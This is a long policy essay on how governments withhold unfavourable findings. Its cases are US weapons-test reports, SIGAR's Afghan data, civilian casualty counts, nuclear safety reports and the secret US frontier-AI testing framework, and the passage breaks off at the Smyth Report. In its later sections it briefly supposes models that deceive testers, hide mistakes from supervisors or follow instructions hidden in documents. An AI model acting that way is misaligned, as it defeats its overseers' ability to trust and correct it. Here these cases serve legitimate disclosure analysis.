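Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after weapons such as the M16 rifle had reached troops without adequate testing and failed in combat. The office judges whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can see any test records he or she considers necessary. The director must send Congress a report on the year's tests by January 31, and can issue it without the military services' comments if they take too long. The President can remove the director but must tell Congress why.

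The office published a single report each year until December 2021, when Raymond O'Toole, its acting head, announced two editions. The fuller one would be marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI) and go only to Congress and the Pentagon. O'Toole wanted to give them details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", Breaking Defense (2021) reported. The military services, which run the weapons programs, would decide what counted as CUI. The January 2022 public edition left out data on more than 20 programs, according to Breaking Defense (2022).

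The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, soon obtained the CUI edition and published it. Inside Defense reported that it listed the F-35 fighter fleet's average availability as 61 percent, below the Pentagon's goal. But Breaking Defense (2022) read the F-35 section closely and found little that would surprise people who followed the program. At least for the F-35, the CUI label seems to have hidden details of poor performance while protecting little that an adversary couldn't already have found in the trade press.

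Since 1994 the law had required an "unclassified version" of any classified report. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified, so using that label defeated the purpose of the rule without breaking it. In December 2022 Congress closed the gap by requiring the Pentagon's director of operational testing to accompany any classified or CUI report with a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". The following month the director's office returned to a single public report, which the director, Nickolas Guertin, said complied with "both the spirit and letter" of the law.

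The restored report contained a lot of bad news. Most soldiers who tested the Army's new combat goggles had symptoms such as headaches, nausea or eyestrain, and the F-35 program was still sending its units "immature, deficient, and insufficiently tested" software, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023).

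The 2022 amendment covers only the yearly report. The office finished its most comprehensive evaluation of the F-35 in February 2024 and marked it classified, Capaccio reported. POGO obtained a redacted copy through FOIA that November. According to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024), the evaluation described guns that didn't shoot straight and a fleet less reliable than the services expected.

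Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office in May 2025. Congress's auditors found that its authorized civilian staff fell from 126 to 30 and the number of programs it oversees from 265 to 173, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The auditors warned that weapons could now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". If nobody evaluates a test, bad results can go unreported even when officials hide nothing. The office submitted its fiscal year 2025 report on March 13, 2026 (DOT&E, 2026), six weeks after the deadline.

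On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Readers now need a military access card to use the collection, according to Defense News (2026). A defense official explained that adversaries could use AI tools to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American military vulnerabilities.

Removing the links to the old reports mainly inconveniences the public. Adversaries have had years to copy the reports, and POGO still found many of the files at their old addresses on August 17 and has posted its own copies. The worry is reasonable in principle, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal a weakness together, and AI makes them easier to combine. The argument is stronger for future reports, though it could justify withholding almost any account of a weapon's faults.

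POGO thinks the removal appears to break the law. The 2022 amendment only requires the director to send the unrestricted version to Congress, but a separate law requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. In their August 12 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to explain by August 26 what analysis had led to their removal.

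### Afghan forces

Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to investigate how the United States spent money on rebuilding Afghanistan. SIGAR was not part of any other agency, as its head, John Sopko, explained in testimony published by SIGAR. By law, its quarterly reports had to be unclassified, but could include a classified annex if the inspector general thought one necessary. However, SIGAR relied on the military for figures on the Afghan army and police, and the military could classify them.

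In early 2015, the NATO-led command classified its answers to about 31 of SIGAR's questions. FAS's *Govt Backtracks on Classifying Afghanistan Data* quotes a statement from the American command that the Afghan president and the army's chief of general staff wanted to keep data on the readiness of their forces classified. On January 30, SIGAR published its report without the figures. The command declassified most of them a few days later, according to NPR (2017).

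In autumn 2017 the American command again classified or restricted figures that SIGAR (2017) had until then reported publicly, including Afghan casualties and the exact size of the Afghan forces. The public learned only that the forces had about 320,000 members, roughly 9,000 fewer than in the previous quarter. Stars and Stripes reports that this was the first time in eight years that the command had allowed SIGAR to publish only approximate figures.

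This time the command said the data belonged to the Afghan government, which had asked for the classification, according to POGO. The US classification order does protect information supplied by foreign governments, and a government at war has good reasons to hide its losses. But American taxpayers were funding these forces, and the figures had been public for years. In a memo quoted by FAS (2018), SIGAR's staff wrote that none of the withheld material could threaten the American or Afghan missions, and that all of it was essential for judging whether the reconstruction was succeeding. The staff wanted to publish the data, but they had also seen everything the command was withholding.

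In January 2018 the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) reported that the military had told it not to publish how much territory the Afghan government controlled. According to RFE/RL (2018), a military spokesman blamed "a human error in labeling" a day later. He then disclosed that the government controlled or influenced about 56 percent of the country's districts. John Sopko, who led SIGAR, had noted that the number of such districts was falling, according to BloombergQuint's *Pentagon Says Human Error Muzzled Afghanistan Watchdog's Report*.

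SIGAR couldn't release the withheld data, but it could tell readers what was missing. Its table dated October 31, 2017, lists each withheld item, its classification, the justification, and how long the item had been public. Senator Chuck Grassley's office posted the table (SIGAR, 2017). In 2015 and again in 2018, the military reversed itself within days of a SIGAR report that pointed out a gap, but most of the 2017 restrictions lasted longer.

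In 2019 the command stopped assessing control of the districts, saying the results were of little use to commanders. Because nobody collected the figures after that, neither a classified annex nor a declassification review could supply them. After the Afghan army collapsed in August 2021, Sopko said nearly all the information needed to judge whether the army could fight had been classified. Congress set January 31, 2026, as SIGAR's closing date.

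### Civilian casualties

In July 2016 President Obama ordered the Director of National Intelligence to publish yearly figures on strikes against terrorists outside areas of active hostilities, including strikes by the CIA. The first release covered 2009 to 2015 and reported that 473 strikes had killed between 64 and 116 noncombatants. It also included outside groups' estimates of noncombatant deaths, which ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900. The government attributed part of the gap to intelligence that these groups didn't have. The groups could reply that nobody outside the government could check that intelligence.

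The Trump administration did not publish the figures for 2017 and revoked the reporting duty in March 2019, calling it superfluous. By then, section 1057 of a 2017 defense law required the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties each year. As amended, section 1057 has an unusually strong version of the annex clause. The unclassified text must address every item on Congress's list, and the Pentagon must publish that text when it submits the report to Congress, unless the defense secretary certifies in writing that publication would threaten national security. A president can't revoke this duty alone. But it covers only the military, so the public lost the official figures that had included CIA strikes.

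The reports still appear, but the latest, for 2025, was due on May 1, 2026, and didn't reach Congress until August 11. It wasn't yet public when The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) described it that day, but the Pentagon later posted it online.

According to the Department of War's (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), American operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, all in three air strikes in Yemen that April. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that the count for 2024 was two killed and two injured. The public text therefore contained very bad news. It also contained an error about a strike near Saada. The table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, but the paragraph below it reverses the two numbers. The report's totals match the table.

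Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted at least 224 civilians killed in the 2025 Yemen campaign, about 70 more than the Pentagon. This gap may narrow, because on February 1, 2026, the military was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, all reported by nongovernmental organizations. Outside counts have long differed from official ones. Just Security cites a 2021 Airwars estimate that American operations had killed more than 20,000 civilians in seven countries over nearly two decades.

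The count also depends on the definition of a civilian casualty. The Pentagon found none from its strikes on boats that it said belonged to drug traffickers, although these strikes had killed more than a hundred people by the end of 2025. Its count excludes anyone who has lost civilian protection by "engaging in hostilities", and it describes the targets as "narco-terrorists". It refers readers to its manual on the law of war for the difference between a civilian and a combatant. Readers can't check how the Pentagon classified the people in any particular boat.

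The Pentagon has also reduced its ability to find out whom its strikes killed. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's center for preventing civilian harm shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and that its inspector general found officials had stopped funding the database of civilian harm. The next yearly report will be a harder test, because it should cover the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* (2026), from Senator Reed's office, says credible reports put the death toll there at 175 or more, most of them children.

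### American nuclear weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has the strongest publication duty of the five. Congress created it in 1988 to examine safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants, which the board does not help run. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent.

The board can't order a plant to change anything, but it can send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation after letting the department comment on a draft. It must then publish the recommendation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invite public comments. The secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it, and must publish the answer too. An accepted recommendation leads to a plan for carrying it out. The duty to publish doesn't apply to classified information, or to some unclassified nuclear information that the department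 restricts by regulation.

One example is Recommendation 2019-1, from February 2019, which concerned Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The board found that parts of the plant's safety analysis broke federal nuclear safety rules. Some possible accidents with very serious consequences had no adequate safeguards, and the contractor and the federal office supervising it had failed to fix problems they knew about. The board wanted temporary protections, a review of the whole safety analysis, and better equipment to protect weapons from accidents such as a technician falling on one. Energy Secretary Rick Perry accepted the recommendation that spring, and the department followed with a plan.

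Anyone could therefore read, from a body that wasn't responsible for the failure, that a plant handling nuclear bombs wasn't meeting its own safety rules. The recommendation didn't need to reveal how the weapons work. Publication didn't guarantee that the department would fix the problems quickly, but it gave Congress and local residents a specific promise they could follow up on.

The board still depends on the Energy Department for access. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting which facilities and information the board could see, and the board objected publicly. Congress strengthened the board's right of access in 2019. The board also depends on presidents to fill its seats, as the privacy board does.

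### British nuclear safety

Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence, oversees the safety of the country's nuclear submarines and warheads. No statute requires it to publish its annual reports. The ministry released the reports for 2005 to 2015 under freedom of information law.

Those reports were often critical. They flagged "regulatory risks" 86 times and rated 13 of them high priority, according to The Ferret's *‘Devastating’ nuclear accident risks kept under wraps*. The Ferret also quotes the 2014-15 report, which called the lack of skilled staff "the principal threat to the delivery of nuclear safety".

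The defence secretary, Michael Fallon, stopped the releases in 2017, according to The Ferret. In an answer reprinted by Parallel Parliament, a minister said publishing the next two reports would affect national security, and that secrecy didn't prevent independent assessment of the program. In a later answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the government cited "the current security climate".

Researcher Peter Burt had requested the 2015-16 report in September 2017. The Information Commissioner, who hears complaints about refused requests, ruled in December 2018. The decision notice, ICO's *Ministry of Defence* (2018), rejected the ministry's claim that release would harm the conduct of public affairs but accepted that the national security exemption applied. According to Peace News, the commissioner thought the ministry could release part of the report.

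Shortly before a tribunal heard the case, the ministry released four pages. They showed that staff shortages had kept the regulator from completing all its "essential tasks", according to The Ferret's *Nuclear bomb programme struggled with staff shortages, says MoD report*. The ministry had evidently decided it could safely publish this finding after all. 5 Essex Chambers reports that in September 2020 the tribunal ruled that the ministry could withhold the rest on grounds of national security, defence and international relations. The ruling became public only the following July.

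The tribunal's decision is a reason to take the security argument seriously, because it came from judges outside the ministry, but it doesn't explain why ten earlier reports were safe to release. In January 2023 the ministry refused to release documents explaining the 2017 decision.

In August 2025 a different regulator, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency, released files describing leaks of radioactive water from the warhead depot at Coulport after old pipes burst. The depot was as secret as before, but the agency wasn't part of the Ministry of Defence, and Scotland's information commissioner, an outside official, had the power to order the release and used it.

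### Comparing the five

| Report | Legal basis | Author | Who could withhold the facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons tests | Statute | Independent office inside the Pentagon | The military services in 2022, the Pentagon in 2026 | Details cut in 2022 and restored in 2023, all reports removed from the website in 2026 |
| Afghan forces | Statute | Independent inspector general | American and NATO commands | Figures classified in 2015 and 2017, some restored within days |
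| Civilian casualties | Executive order until 2019, and a statute from 2017 | ODNI under the order, the Pentagon under the statute | The same officials and the agencies concerned | Figures including CIA strikes ended, military figures continue |
| American nuclear plants | Statute | Independent board | Energy Department | Critical findings published along with the secretary's answer |
| British nuclear safety | None | Regulator inside the ministry | The ministry | Critical reports released for ten years, then withheld |

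These five cases were chosen, so they can't prove a general rule, and they are better for showing how bad news can be left out of public reports than how often it is. Most of them are well known because somebody fought over the withheld material, while a report that quietly left out its worst findings might never attract attention. All five also concern defense.

Statutes seem to have helped keep the reports public. One president revoked the executive order's reporting duty, and one minister ended the British releases, while every American duty set by statute outlasted attempts to narrow it. Congress also fixed the law only about a year after the Pentagon introduced its CUI edition. But officials don't always follow a statute. The Pentagon removed the weapons reports from its website despite two laws meant to keep them available, and the surveillance ruling is still secret after its deadline.

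The author's independence mattered less than I expected, at least when the author needed someone else's data. SIGAR was the most independent author, but it still lost figures because the military controlled them. The nuclear safety board is also independent, but its staff can inspect the plants, so its findings rely less on figures that the department chooses to supply. The Pentagon was reporting on its own forces, yet it disclosed 153 deaths that they had caused. But journalists and aid groups had already documented the strikes in Yemen, which may have made those deaths hard to leave out.

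Unfavorable findings were clearly at risk of being withheld. The Afghan restrictions came as the Afghan forces were shrinking and the government was losing ground, and the CUI edition contained details of the F-35's poor performance. Yet all five authors published damaging findings, and some did so for years. Officials cited security for everything they withheld, except when they blamed a labeling error, and outsiders can't tell how much the wish to avoid embarrassment contributed. The quick reversals of Afghan restrictions suggest that some of the security claims were weak.

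In three of the cases, officials also reduced the work that produces bad news. The Pentagon cut its weapons testers, the command in Afghanistan stopped assessing districts, and the center for preventing civilian harm lost most of its staff. A law about what to publish can't prevent this unless it also requires officials to run the tests, collect the data and pay the staff. Congress tried this for the weapons testers in December 2025, when it required the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Warren and Norcross wrote in their letter that the auditors' findings suggest the Pentagon hasn't yet complied.

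## What is the public told about the US government's secret AI work?

By the end of 2026 the US government had a secret process for testing frontier models. The government finished the framework for it by August 1 but hasn't published it. The framework comes from Executive Order 14409, which doesn't require officials to publish anything. The public knows about the process mainly from the order's text, press reports and a FOIA lawsuit.

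### How the testing framework works

President Trump signed the order on June 2, and the White House published its full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with the companies that develop them.

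A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, that it has crossed a threshold in the classified process. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The process measures only cyber capabilities, so officials wouldn't learn from it whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its developer can control it.

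Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to other trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release that news reports usually give as the endpoint.

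The order says it doesn't authorize any mandatory license or permit for new models, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. Presumably the agency can test any model it can buy access to.

On August 3 the White House said its AI framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed to reporters that the White House would discuss the framework with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents.

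### Reasons for the secrecy

Officials have said much more about why they want to test models than about why they won't publish the framework. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order will strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. A spokeswoman called it a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. Neither statement meets Thompson's rule that a government should publicly justify keeping a policy secret.

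In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist defends the secrecy around the White House's AI framework. He grants that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence. But he thinks officials have little to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as safe. In his view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new capabilities, some of which could be useful for cyber attack and defense and are worth keeping private.

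This is a good argument for classifying the test results, and there are other reasons to classify the benchmarks. A developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it, and published test questions can end up in training data. The argument is weaker for the framework, because the order already reveals the 30 days and the trusted partners, and the largest developers have read at least a draft of the rest.

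Many critics object to the companies' access. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for a review whose terms only its larger competitors know. However, the review may not apply to small developers. According to a Politico report that Semafor cites, it would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software.

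Members of Congress attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" within days of the announcement, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What the FOIA suit produced

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, used FOIA on August 7 to request records about the framework. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It wants to know what the framework says, which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, supported by a declaration from California state senator Josh Becker.

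Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This goes further than the public evidence, since the order disclaims any licensing power. But outsiders can't check how voluntary the framework is without reading it. The government is also a large customer for AI, so a developer might hesitate to refuse a request even if it legally could.

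The science office responded to the suit within two weeks by releasing 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. The pages reveal almost nothing about the framework itself, though they show that Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

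On September 15 the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, apparently the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the order created
- the documents that identify the trusted partners
- records of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

The government answered on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index of the records that the government sent with its letter.

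| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, privileged advice and communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | Privileged advice and communications |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

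The index is more informative than the 132 redacted pages. It shows that officials began approving partners in June, five weeks before they finished the framework, and were still approving them in September. The government cited only one record on its legal authority, a draft of an order, and listed no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The national security ground is hard to reconcile with the White House's August description of the framework as unclassified, because this FOIA exemption covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework after the request arrived, which Executive Order 13526 permits, or the August description may have been imprecise. The letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which doesn't exactly match any of the three levels of harm in that order.

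The claim of privilege is also open to challenge because this framework is final, and the privilege for internal deliberations protects drafts and advice but usually not policies an agency has adopted. A separate privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, so the government may still win. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims by November 6.

### The testing center

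A civilian agency, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, used to publish some of what the government learned about frontier models. The department set it up in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its new instructions were to lead "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By then President Trump had already repealed a 2023 order that required companies to share safety data with the government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

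In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. People familiar with the matter said the halt would last while the government implemented the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. The center kept testing models internally. White House officials had also made it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

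The framework was ready by August 1, and members of Congress began asking that month why the center had not resumed publication. It still had not done so in November. No statute required the center to publish its assessments, so officials could stop the reports without breaking a law or explaining themselves.

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The agency's sources were two former government officials who wanted anonymity to protect current staff, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, La Nación's reprint of the story.

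Critics worry that political officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money. The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center, but said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

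The halt to publication probably matters more to the public than the new reporting line. An agency that answers to the White House can still publish useful test results, and readers could compare them with the developers' own. When the center publishes nothing, a finding could be softened or dropped without anyone outside noticing. The new reporting line does make the center less likely to publish something the White House dislikes.

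### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The force's vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that US intelligence agencies had been seeking a greater role in evaluating advanced models. Clayton's appointment gives them a role in making policy.

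The group has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it will also consider whether AI labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

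The report goes to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. News accounts of the group's charter mention no duty to publish it, and the White House has released few details about the group. Trump said the group would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Being consulted wouldn't give them a right to read the report. The separate report from the science and technology advisers may be easier to obtain because their council has normally published its work.

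Even the proposed duty on AI labs would require them to inform the government, not the public. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the group lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether the group would lead to concrete protections or serve as public relations. Clayton also heads the office responsible for publishing the overdue FISA court ruling, and that delay isn't an encouraging precedent.

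### Inventories and reports to Congress

The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, requires federal agencies to keep inventories of their current and planned uses of AI and to publish them where practicable. The public can look up, for example, whether a civilian agency uses AI to sort benefit claims.

The inventories leave out almost all of the government's secret AI work. The Office of Management and Budget's instructions, memorandum M-25-21 (2025), exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from compiling them, and don't cover AI in national security systems anywhere in the government. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarizes the definition of these systems as federal information systems that involve intelligence, code-making and code-breaking for national security, command of military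 forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. The definition includes systems that others operate on the government's behalf, so giving the work to a contractor wouldn't bring it into the inventories.

Extending the inventories to secret systems would be of limited help, because an inventory entry describes what a system is for. Readers might learn that an intelligence agency uses AI to translate documents, but not that the model failed a test or did something its operators had forbidden.

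An earlier presidential memorandum, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), partly filled this gap inside the government. It set AI policy for the national security agencies, and an accompanying framework required them to inventory their high-impact AI uses every year.

Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This presumably ended the inventory requirement. Under the new memorandum, officials had 90 days to write a policy on AI in national security systems that would include "reporting requirements", but it didn't specify who would receive the reports.

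When the new memorandum requires a report to a named recipient, that recipient is usually in the White House. For example, agencies must generally cut ties with contractors that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and if an agency head grants an exception, two presidential advisers must be notified in writing within 30 days. The published text requires no report to Congress.

Congress has asked the Pentagon for some reports on AI. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal year 2026 created a committee to study AI systems more advanced than today's, whose report is due by January 31, 2027. Both reports go to the congressional defense committees. If a reporting law contains the usual clause allowing a classified annex, the posting law that POGO invoked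 for the weapons reports should require the unclassified text to be published online.

These reports could tell the public a good deal about policy, but neither is a requirement to report safety findings. If a secret model deceived its testers, neither report's basic subject would clearly require the Pentagon to describe the deception.

### What is known about classified AI development

The secret tests under Executive Order 14409 cover models that companies have built themselves and mostly intend to sell. If a system's development were itself classified, the public might never learn that the system existed. Classified development of frontier models is still largely a proposal.

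The best public evidence of the government's plans is NSPM-11. It lets agencies customize commercial models, or "develop AI technologies internally" when a commercial product isn't suitable for security or operational reasons. It also calls for a plan to give the national security agencies enough computing power. The plan should include high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a range for testing AI. The memorandum also directs agencies to set up exchanges for sharing data and models.

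A government would need facilities like these to train a frontier model in secret, but also to run commercial models on classified networks. The second, more modest explanation may be all that officials have in mind, since the memorandum directs agencies to give their staff the best commercial models without delay. The published text neither announces nor rules out a secret frontier model.

Agencies will produce some safety findings, because the memorandum requires testing and says that AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Agencies had 120 days to submit standard testing methods, "at appropriate classification levels", for the White House to review before any publication. The public might therefore learn how agencies test their systems, but the memorandum has no provision for publishing the results. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential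 Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as dealing with failures of AI systems, including malfunctions and attacks, but the published text doesn't use the phrase anywhere else. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or it may belong to the classified annex that was due by early September, in which case the rules for handling incidents are secret.

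In Pozen's terms, the general possibility of classified AI development is a fairly shallow secret because anyone can read the memorandum that permits such work, but a particular program could still be a deep secret.

### What developers publish now

Most public knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that build them. They publish much of it voluntarily, although California now requires large developers to disclose some. The right-hand column of the table is a judgment about what would happen under ordinary classification rules.

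| What the public gets now | If the model were part of a classified program |
|---|---|
| Reports on a new model's capabilities, tests and safeguards | Would probably stop |
| Company policies on when a model needs stronger safeguards | Could continue, without saying how the company applied them to the program |
| Accounts of incidents, such as models hacking outside systems | Would probably stop |
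| Reports by outside evaluators | Only evaluators with clearances could take part, and agencies would decide what they could publish |
| Research papers on alignment and control | Some could continue after government review |
| Access to the model itself | Would stop, along with independent testing by the public |

The last row is easy to overlook. Thousands of people who have no agreement with a developer test its models by using them, and they find faults that the developer missed or didn't mention. Readers of a public report on a classified model would not have this check, so they would depend much more on the author's honesty.

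The current arrangements are also fragile. Developers can limit what outside evaluators see or stop working with them, as the Associated Press story notes. In September the administration asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but it hasn't said how it will monitor them.

A developer with a classified contract could keep publishing tests of its commercial models, because the government wouldn't normally own or control those tests. Disclosure is harder when the classified and commercial models share a fault. For example, if a developer discovers during classified work that a training method makes models deceptive, and it used the same method in a commercial product, the program's secrecy rules could stop it from explaining the danger to its customers.

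## Which AI safety findings could be published without helping a rival?

A safety finding can contain several facts, some much more sensitive than others. Suppose testers discover that a secret model hides its mistakes from supervisors. Their report would reveal that the model exists, roughly what it can do, how they tested it, and perhaps which part of its training caused the problem. Citizens mainly need to know that the model deceived people and whether anyone has fixed the problem. A rival, such as a foreign government building similar systems or a hacker trying to misuse this one, would be more interested in the rest.

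### The case for withholding

Intelligence analysts often combine scraps of information that mean little separately. A job advertisement, an electricity contract and a count of safety incidents may each be harmless, but together they could show where a secret laboratory is, how fast it is growing and what its staff are struggling with. Officials use this possibility to justify withholding even harmless-looking facts, a justification known as the mosaic argument. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) considers it uncontroversial that information can be combined this way, but notes that people usually raise the point as an argument for withholding it.

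The argument is particularly strong against a duty to report regularly. Someone with five years of detailed incident counts might be able to tell when a program expanded or when a new kind of model arrived, which no single count would show.

American courts have accepted this reasoning. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of people and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, its research project on brainwashing and interrogation. The Court warned that small pieces of data "may aid in piecing together bits of other information". After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Justice Department refused to name the people it had detained, partly because a full list might help terrorists work out the course of the investigation. A trial judge ordered it to release the names, but a divided appeals court reversed that order in *Center for National Security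 Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Sentelle, 2003).

A rival can also benefit just from hearing that something is possible. Research managers may refuse to fund a project that might never work. If the US government announced that a secret model could do something no public model could, a rival would know the goal was achievable and could spend heavily on it, even without learning anything about the method.

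Findings about weaknesses carry a more direct danger. If a report revealed that a military model follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads, an adversary could plant such instructions. Retraining the model might take months and might not fully remove the fault. Officials also can't take a finding back after a rival has read it, so when they are unsure how much it would help, withholding it for now looks like the safer choice.

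These are good reasons for caution, but the mosaic argument has no obvious stopping point, since almost any fact could reveal something when combined with others. Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) accepts the theory as "essentially valid" but finds that agencies have applied it in ways nobody can disprove. He wants judges to examine such claims more closely. In the detainee case, Sentelle's opinion repeated the government's claim that every detainee had access to a lawyer. By the time the court ruled, the department's own inspector general had raised serious questions about this, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003). Publishing the names would have helped outsiders check the government's claim.

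The same court was more demanding in July 2025. In *Hettena v. Central Intelligence Agency*, reprinted by FindLaw, a journalist had asked for an internal CIA report on a prisoner who died during interrogation at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The CIA blacked out most of it, including the findings on whether its officers had obstructed the investigation. The judges agreed with most of the redactions, but they couldn't see why the CIA had to hide the general conclusion about obstruction, which it could presumably disclose without identifying any people or evidence. They sent the case back for a better explanation without ordering any release. Similarly, it might often be possible to disclose that a model deceived its testers without revealing the secret details.

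### The Smyth Report

In 1945, the US government had to decide how much to publish about a secret technology, the atomic bomb. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, had asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an official account. The government released the Smyth Report on August 12, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

Smyth wanted citizens to know enough to make decisions about atomic energy. But according to *The Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2017), General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, feared that the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on the bomb would let secrets slip if they didn't know what they could discuss. Publishing the report was also meant to protect the remaining secrets, by letting these people talk about anything in it and nothing else.

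The rules for what Smyth could include, which he drew up with Groves's adviser Richard Tolman, appear in Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*. They had three parts:

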